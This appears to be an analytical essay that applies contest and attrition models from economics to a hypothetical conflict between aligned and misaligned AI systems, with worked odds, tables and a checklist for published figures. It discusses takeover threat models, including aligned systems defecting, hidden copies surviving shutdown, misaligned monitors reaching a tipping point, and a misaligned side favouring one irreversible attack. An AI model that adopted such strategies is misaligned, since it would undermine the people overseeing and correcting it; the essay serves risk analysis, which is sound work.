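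*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) reports an experiment in which 96 students played a siege game. The attacker needs to win one battle, and the defender has to win them all. Whoever spends more wins the battle, and both sides lose what they spend. When surviving was worth three times as much to the defender as a breakthrough was to the attacker, defenders survived 41% of three-battle sieges and 27% of four-battle ones.

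In the three-battle sieges, defenders won 65% of first battles, 79% of second battles and 80% of third battles. They knew when the siege would end and spent more as the end came closer, so their falling risk of defeat isn't evidence that defenders learn to repair weaknesses. In Deck and Sheremeta's theory, a rational defender facing an endless siege should surrender at once. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) similarly found that a defender who must hold many fronts against simultaneous attacks can expect to gain nothing, even with an advantage on each front. In these models, surrender is no worse than defeat and saves the expense of fighting, which is a strange assumption when the prize is survival.

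AI conflict would probably mix the patterns. Defenders can make a known attack harder to repeat, as the UK AI Security Institute did after the July incident, but attackers may keep finding new ones, as they did against KataGo. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the defender's system learns from failures that the defender never sees, which could put the contest in the table's top row.

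If attacks continue indefinitely, even a small risk that never falls makes the defender's eventual defeat almost certain. For example, if repairs halve an original 1% risk after each attack, but every attack also has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a new way, the defender survives 50 attacks 93% of the time and 1,000 attacks 36% of the time.

Counting attacks can also exaggerate the danger. If 50 copies of an AI system all try the same trick, and there is a 1% chance that the trick works at all, the defender has a 99% chance of surviving all 50 attempts. The 61% figure applies only if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

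### Why only one side may be able to lose for good

Eubanks contrasts surviving through many independent copies, any of which can replace the rest, with the option left to something that cannot be copied, which is to keep getting better at foreseeing threats. Copying is more robust. In one example, each copy has a 50% chance of failing every year, but the owner replaces the failures and adds one more copy annually. The chance that the copies never all fail in the same year is 29%, even over unlimited time.

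A misaligned AI's goals could outlast its shutdown, because a hidden copy might remain or a developer might accidentally train another system with similar goals. Humanity has no backup, and although people can spread out and store supplies, those measures work best against dangers that strike in one place. A hostile AI could look for the survivors.

The result is a contest that one side can keep re-entering and the other can lose only once. Suppose the aligned side wins each contest 90% of the time, and each victory has a chance r of leading to another contest. The chance S that it never loses satisfies

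S = 0.9 × ((1 − r) + r × S)

S is 88% if r is 20%, and 64% if r is 80%. If r is 100%, every victory leads to another contest, and the aligned side is certain to lose eventually. A modeller who reports 90% as people's chance of a good future assumes that r is zero.

The asymmetry is weaker than it first appears. A misaligned system with unusual goals may well be gone for good once people delete it, and its successors may have different goals. Such a system would have as much reason to fear permanent defeat as people do. People could also end the series of contests by learning to align AI reliably or by ceasing to build dangerous systems. Many human defeats, such as losing control of a company's data centres for a week, would be reversible.

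A victory may have to be maintained continually. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to people, misaligned variants that leave nothing will outgrow them unless penalties take at least 10% of the misaligned variants' resources on average. When the monitors come from the same AI population, there is also a tipping point. If misaligned variants would lose 40% on average when all the monitors are aligned, they die out as long as they make up less than 75% of the population. Above 75%, too few aligned monitors remain and the misaligned variants take over.

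### What elimination does to the incentive to fight

Irreversible defeat also changes who wants to fight. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models rulers who can attack their neighbours. The winner of a war takes all the loser's resources, and the loser is eliminated. The rulers care only about how many resources they end up with, and wars destroy nothing.

With the ratio form, which side has an incentive to fight depends on whether m is above or below 1. If a side with 90 units fights a side with 10 and m is 1, the larger side can expect 90% of the 100 units, which is what it already has, so neither side gains by fighting. If m is 2, the larger side's expected total rises to 98.8, so it wants to fight. If m is 0.5, the smaller side's expected total rises from 10 to 25, so the smaller side wants to attack.

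Dziubiński and colleagues proved that with three or more rulers and m above 1, every ruler attacks when given the chance, until only one is left. Even weak rulers attack, because waiting lets their enemies grow. Suppose a ruler with 10 units faces two others with 10 and 20, and m is 2. Fighting them one after the other gives it a 25% chance of beating both. If it waits until one has absorbed the other, it faces 30 units and its chance is 10%.

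When m is below 1, waiting is better. With m at 0.5, the same ruler has a 25% chance if it fights the others in turn and a 37% chance if it waits. Peace can then last because each ruler fears that one war would lead to more wars and end in elimination. But peace is impossible if one ruler is rich enough, since everyone else wants to capture its resources. An aligned side with 90% of the compute might be in that position.

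Dziubiński and colleagues apply the model to the rise of the first Chinese empire, but they found no clear empirical evidence about which kind of contest success function real wars follow. They also note that dislike of risk has the same effect as losses from war. If two sides held resources in a 90:10 division and both valued them by the curved function from the start of this section, staking everything on a single war would reduce their combined value by 39%, even if the war destroyed nothing. With m at 2, the stronger side would prefer keeping its 90% for certain to a 98.8% chance of winning everything.

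In the long-term version of Chang and Luo's model, by contrast, the winner never has to arm again if the loser disappears, which makes fighting more attractive to sides that care about the future. Suppose two equal sides each spend 20 units a year on arms and keep 30. A war would leave the winner with 30 units in the first year and 70 in every later year, and the loser with nothing. With these amounts fixed, a war that each side has an even chance of winning is better for both than an armed peace if each values next year's output at more than 75% of this year's.

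Elimination can take more than one battle. In an extension of their model, Dziubiński and colleagues let the winner of each battle take only one piece of territory, so the loser can fight on and recover. Between two rulers, the wars still end with one of them holding everything, whatever the value of m.

But the odds are very different. If the reference case's 100 units are divided into ten equal pieces, nine of them aligned, and each battle at m = 1 moves one piece to the winner, the aligned side has a 99.8% chance of eventually taking everything, compared with 90% in a single decisive battle. If it lost the first battle, it would still have eight pieces against two and would usually recover. A misaligned side with a tenth of the compute would therefore much prefer one attack that people could not undo, while the aligned side would benefit from anything that let it lose a battle and keep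 fighting.

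## Reworking the reference case and choosing a better model

Several problems that appeared separately in earlier examples could happen together in a real conflict. The aligned side might lose some of its systems, respond late and face an opponent that had grown, all in the same week.

### Putting the corrections together

The reference case has 90 units of aligned compute against 10 misaligned units, with m = 1. Suppose now that a tenth of the aligned compute defects and only a third of the rest responds in time. Suppose also that each misaligned unit is twice as effective as an aligned one, and that the misaligned side doubled its compute before attacking while the aligned side's stayed the same. These numbers are illustrative, as are the 90 and the 10.

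| Corrections, added one after another | Aligned against misaligned strength | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 against 10 | 90% | 98.8% |
| A tenth of the aligned compute defects | 81 against 19 | 81% | 95% |
| A third of the rest responds in time | 27 against 19 | 59% | 67% |
| Misaligned units are twice as effective | 27 against 38 | 42% | 34% |
| The misaligned side doubles its compute | 27 against 76 | 26% | 11% |

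Together, the four corrections reduce the aligned side's chance to 26%. Applied separately, they reduce it by 9, 15, 8 and 8 percentage points, and none takes it below 75%. Adding up these separate losses could wrongly suggest a final chance of about 50%.

Adding up the losses fails because each correction divides the odds, so the corrections multiply. The reference case gives the aligned side odds of 9 to 1. Defection divides them by about 2.1, the late response by 3, and each doubling by 2:

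9 / (2.1 × 3 × 2 × 2) ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 are a 26% chance. The same correction lowers the chance by more percentage points when the sides are closer in strength. Doubling the misaligned side's strength lowers a 90% chance to 82%, but a 50% chance to 33%.

The aligned side starts with a ninefold advantage, so for any value of m it remains the favourite as long as the corrections multiply to less than nine.

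### Which inputs matter most

The next table applies each correction alone, then removes it from the full set.

| Correction | Applied alone, m = 1 | Removed from the full set, m = 1 | Removed from the full set, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth defects | 81% | 43% | 36% |
| A third responds in time | 75% | 52% | 53% |
| Twice the effectiveness | 82% | 42% | 34% |
| Twice the compute | 82% | 42% | 34% |
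| For comparison | 90% with no corrections | 26% with all four | 11% with all four |

The speed of response changes the answer most, but mainly because the example divides the responding compute by three and only doubles the other side's strength. Equal factors have equal effects in the ratio form, so the input with the widest range of plausible values deserves the most research. That will often be growth, because it compounds. If the aligned side's advantage halved every six months, as in the earlier example, two years of growth would divide the odds by 16.

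Defection follows a different rule, since it weakens one side and strengthens the other. It does the most damage when the misaligned side is small. If the aligned side had 99 units against 1 and a tenth of them defected, the misaligned side would grow from 1 unit to almost 11. The aligned side's odds would fall by a factor of 12, compared with about 2 in the reference case.

The result also depends on how much strength the defectors add. The combined calculation assumes that the nine defecting units become as effective as the other misaligned units and double in number along with them. If they keep their ordinary strength instead, the misaligned side has a strength of 49 units, and the aligned side's chance is 36%.

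### Corrections that favour the defenders

Other assumptions that are just as reasonable raise the aligned side's chance of winning. If the misaligned side is half as effective because it has to hide, and people have found and shut down a fifth of its compute, its ten units fall to eight, which are only as effective as four. The aligned side's chance is then 96%, or 99.8% if m is 2.

These corrections multiply the odds by 2.5 but raise the aligned side's chance by only 6 percentage points. Dividing the odds by 2.5 would have lowered it by 12. A high probability has more room to fall than to rise, so uncertainty about the inputs should lower a high estimate. Someone who thought the 9-to-1 odds were equally likely to be 25 times too high or 25 times too low should put the aligned side's average chance at about 63%, even if their best guess of the odds were still 9 to 1.

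### When the corrections come together

The combined calculation treats the four corrections as separate facts, but one cause might produce several of them. For example, a misaligned AI that was very good at planning would probably hide well, recruit other systems, get more out of each unit of compute and find ways to acquire more compute.

Suppose each correction has a one in five chance of applying. If the corrections are independent, the aligned side's average chance of winning is 81%, and it has only a 2% chance of ending up as the weaker side. If they all apply together or not at all, the average falls only to 77%, but the chance of ending up as the weaker side rises to 20%.

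Some corrections offset each other. A misaligned side that gains from surprise also loses strength by hiding, so it makes little sense to include the late response without that loss. If only a third of the aligned compute responds in time but the misaligned side's strength has fallen to four, the aligned side's chance of winning is 88%, close to its original value.

Two corrections can also count the same effect twice, as when a measured growth in strength already includes the gain in effectiveness. In that case, removing one of the two doublings raises the aligned side's chance from 26% to 42%.

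### The case for keeping the simple model

A range from 26% to 96% is a poor forecast, but the formula is simple enough that the reasons for the range are easy to find. A reader who doubts that a tenth of the aligned compute would defect can substitute another number and get the new answer in a minute. This is useful because people in this debate disagree about almost every input.

The direction of an effect is often more reliable than its size. A unit that defects hurts the aligned side more than one that breaks down, whatever m is. Economists mostly use contest models for this kind of conclusion. Chang, Sanders and Walia (2010), in *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions*, call the approach a reasonable qualitative assumption about how the sides' aims interact. In one model they review, wars tend to drag on when both sides value political control about equally. They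 think this fits the civil war in Sierra Leone, where the government and the rebels both wanted the diamond mines and could make similar use of them.

The contest success function's curved shape makes models with many rounds hard or impossible to solve, so modellers usually assume two sides that look no further than the next period. Chang and colleagues conclude that no contest model seems to capture all the dynamics of conflict, but that each probably describes one aspect of war reasonably well.

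Prediction is harder still when the event happens only once. Beckmann and Reimer (2014), in *Dynamics of Military Conflict*, argue that game theory is better at explaining averages than single decisions. A divisional commander can use it to anticipate how many platoons will behave, because their deviations should cancel out. A battalion commander facing one particular opponent can't rely on this averaging. By the same reasoning, a contest model should better predict the results of thousands of small break-in attempts by AI systems than the result of one decisive conflict.

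### What laboratory tests support

Durham and colleagues (1998) tested one part of the theory, the paradox of power, in 24 experiments with 279 participants. According to Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory* (2003), participants played the standard game in pairs, each dividing an endowment between production and taking from the other. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one each round.

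Durham and colleagues found that the results overwhelmingly supported the theory's predicted equilibrium over full cooperation, which would have earned both partners more. Choices drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially among people who kept the same partner and in the sixteenth round. Partners also tended to depart from the prediction in the same direction, which Durham and colleagues took as a sign that people were learning to cooperate.

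The paradox appeared under some of the rules the researchers tried, where incomes differed less than endowments. When the rules gave larger rewards for taking, people produced less, as the theory predicts. Duffy and Kim also describe a 2001 test by Carter and Anderton in which the defender chose first and the attacker could see that choice. Making attacks more effective relative to defence changed the amount of attacking, again as predicted.

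These results support the part of the model that concerns choices. They can't show whether real conflicts follow the ratio form or any other contest success function, because the experimenters set the rule for dividing income. Evidence on that has to come from contests where nobody fixed the outcome by formula, such as the board games and battles used to estimate m.

How much people spend is harder to predict than whether their spending will rise or fall. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed a sample of contest experiments and found that in the median experiment, participants spent 72% more than the theory predicts. Possible explanations include mistakes and the pleasure of winning. If both sides overspend in the same proportion, the ratio form gives the same odds and there is less left to win. But a poor side may have nothing more to spend. When each side in the reference case chooses how hard to fight,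 the misaligned side already commits all ten of its units. If the aligned side committed 72% more than its calculated 21.6 units, or about 37, its chance of winning would rise from 68% to 79%.

Repeated contact can push behaviour the other way. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the standard production-and-fighting game and found that people who met repeatedly put much less into fighting, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Peace often came only after heavy early fighting and required players to send a costly signal, a process that a single-round model cannot represent.

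Duffy and Kim used larger groups in their own experiment. In each of 30 rounds, ten people chose to be producers or predators, and the producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. The overall results were near the theoretical prediction, but producers often defended too little, which encouraged too many people to become predators. In a few rounds of one session, everyone chose predation, so nobody produced anything. Duffy and Kim then added an eleventh person, who set one level of defence for all producers. Coordination became nearly perfect, and predation disappeared.

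Numbers from ten people in a laboratory are not a sound basis for estimates about AI systems. But the experiment gives some reason to ask who on the aligned side could set a common standard of defence, which a total of 90 units doesn't address.

### When a static model is a fair guide

A static model works best for a short, open contest between known sides over something they can divide. One example is a weekend hacking competition between two teams of AI systems that split the prize money in proportion to their points. Neither team has time to grow much, and each knows who the other is and when the contest starts. If m were estimated from a few past competitions, the ratio form could be quite accurate.

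The right repair depends on which condition fails. If the fight is long, the modeller needs to track losses and reinforcements over time. If the sides learn from each other, the model has to let them change their choices. If nobody knows who the sides are, it is better to list several possibilities first and give each a probability, because no formula can identify the sides. If the prize is survival, a dynamic model won't help unless it also includes how likely people are to survive each outcome.

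### Attrition models

Vandenbroucke turned Lanchester's attrition equations for a battle into a model of a whole war by adding a steady flow of reinforcements. With x and y as the aligned and misaligned forces, a and b as their loss rates, and r and s as their reinforcements per month, the equations become

dx/dt = −a × y + r and dy/dt = −b × x + s

Suppose each unit on either side destroys a tenth of an opposing unit per month. The aligned side then wins if

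0.1x + r > 0.1y + s

In the reference case, the aligned side leads by 80 units, but the misaligned side would eventually win if its reinforcements exceeded the aligned side's by more than 8 units a month. If each unit destroyed only half as much per month, an advantage of more than 4 units a month would be enough. So when the fighting is slower, a head start matters less relative to growth.

The model can also show how quickly reinforcements must arrive for the aligned side to win. In the combined example, 27 aligned units respond in time to face a strength of 76, which we can treat as 76 ordinary units. Another 54 aligned units are still on the way. If they arrive at an even pace and neither side gets anything else, the aligned side wins only if all of them arrive within just under two months. The static formula can give a chance of winning for 27 units or for 81, but not for a force that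 grows from 27 to 81 over several weeks.

Vandenbroucke considers two ways for a war to end. One side may run out of weapons, or its losses may grow until political pressure forces it to stop. The second ending could favour a misaligned side that didn't care about its losses, even if it was losing on the battlefield. In the version where one side fights until it has nothing left, extra resources for the winner shorten the war and reduce the losses on both sides, which is an argument for responding with overwhelming strength.

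All this depends on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model makes decisions, the rates of destruction never change, and fighting doesn't damage either side's factories. Chance still plays no part, so a modeller who wants a probability has to run the model with many possible rates and count how often each side wins. Vandenbroucke could compare his model with the shipping losses of a real war, but no similar record exists for AI conflict.

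### Games over time and simulations

Another approach keeps the decisions and adds time. Beckmann and Reimer tried three versions. The first was a game in which one country doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, and the rival can hold a military exercise to show its strength. Raising the cost of war for both countries did not prevent war, because missing information caused it. Such games are informative when small, but more realistic detail makes them very laborious to solve, and they may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them.

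In the second version, two sides built up their forces continuously, arming heavily at first and less later, but a single battle at the end still decided the outcome. Beckmann and Reimer could not find a version with a series of battles that they could solve exactly while keeping a standard contest success function.

So they turned to simulation. In their third version, the sides fight one battle per period, and each loses a fraction of its resources equal to its opponent's share of the total fighting effort. The opponent gains those resources. Each side expects its opponent to repeat its last choice, works out the best reply, and moves part of the way towards it. How far it moves in each period represents how fast it reacts.

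Beckmann and Reimer report two typical results. When one side was better prepared for war and the other was richer and more productive, the better-prepared side won at first and the richer side won in the end, much as in the Second World War. When the sides differed only in speed of reaction, the faster one won. The first result is encouraging for an aligned side that loses early battles, if it can survive them. The second is less encouraging, because AI systems can act much faster than the people who oversee them.

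The result of the reference case depends heavily on the rule that each side takes a share of the other's resources in battle. Suppose each side commits ten units to the first battle. Because their efforts are equal, each side loses half its resources to the other. The aligned side loses 45 of its 90 units and gains 5 of the misaligned side's 10, so both end up with 50, before counting production or the cost of fighting. That could be realistic if the misaligned side can take over the computers it breaks into. If it can only damage them, the rule greatly exaggerates its gains.

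A simulation also needs starting efforts, productivities and reaction speeds for each side, and a result that holds for one set of values may fail for another. Results also depend on how the sides form expectations. A simulated defender that always expects next month to resemble the last one will be surprised by every sudden change, so the simulation can show how much harm a surprise does but not whether a sensible defender would have seen it coming.

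### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, people write a detailed story about how a conflict might unfold, or play governments, companies and AI systems. They don't need a formula for who wins, and they can do things that no variable represents, such as merging two firms, refusing an inspection or offering a deal to one of the misaligned systems.

Scenario exercises are good at finding what a numerical model has left out. A modeller can note every event that changed the balance between the sides and add an input for any that the model lacks. The exercises are poor at producing probabilities, because each follows only one path, which depends on what its designers find plausible. People who play AI systems will also tend to think like humans.

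### A checklist for a published figure

These questions should expose most of the problems in a claim such as "the aligned side has a 90% chance of winning".

- Does the percentage refer to one battle, the whole conflict or an average share of the prize?
- Does the compute total count what each side owns, or what it could actually use on the day of an attack?
- What evidence puts each system on the aligned side, and would copies of one model all defect together?
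- Did the estimate of m come from the same measure of strength that the author puts into the formula?
- Who chooses when the conflict starts, and what would the figure be a year later if current growth rates continued?
- Has the author left out a correction, or counted one twice under different names?
- Can the losing side try again, and would people survive each outcome?
- How wrong would the odds have to be to make the other side the favourite? For a 90% chance the answer is a factor of nine, which three doublings almost reach. For a 99% chance it is a factor of 99, which takes nearly seven.
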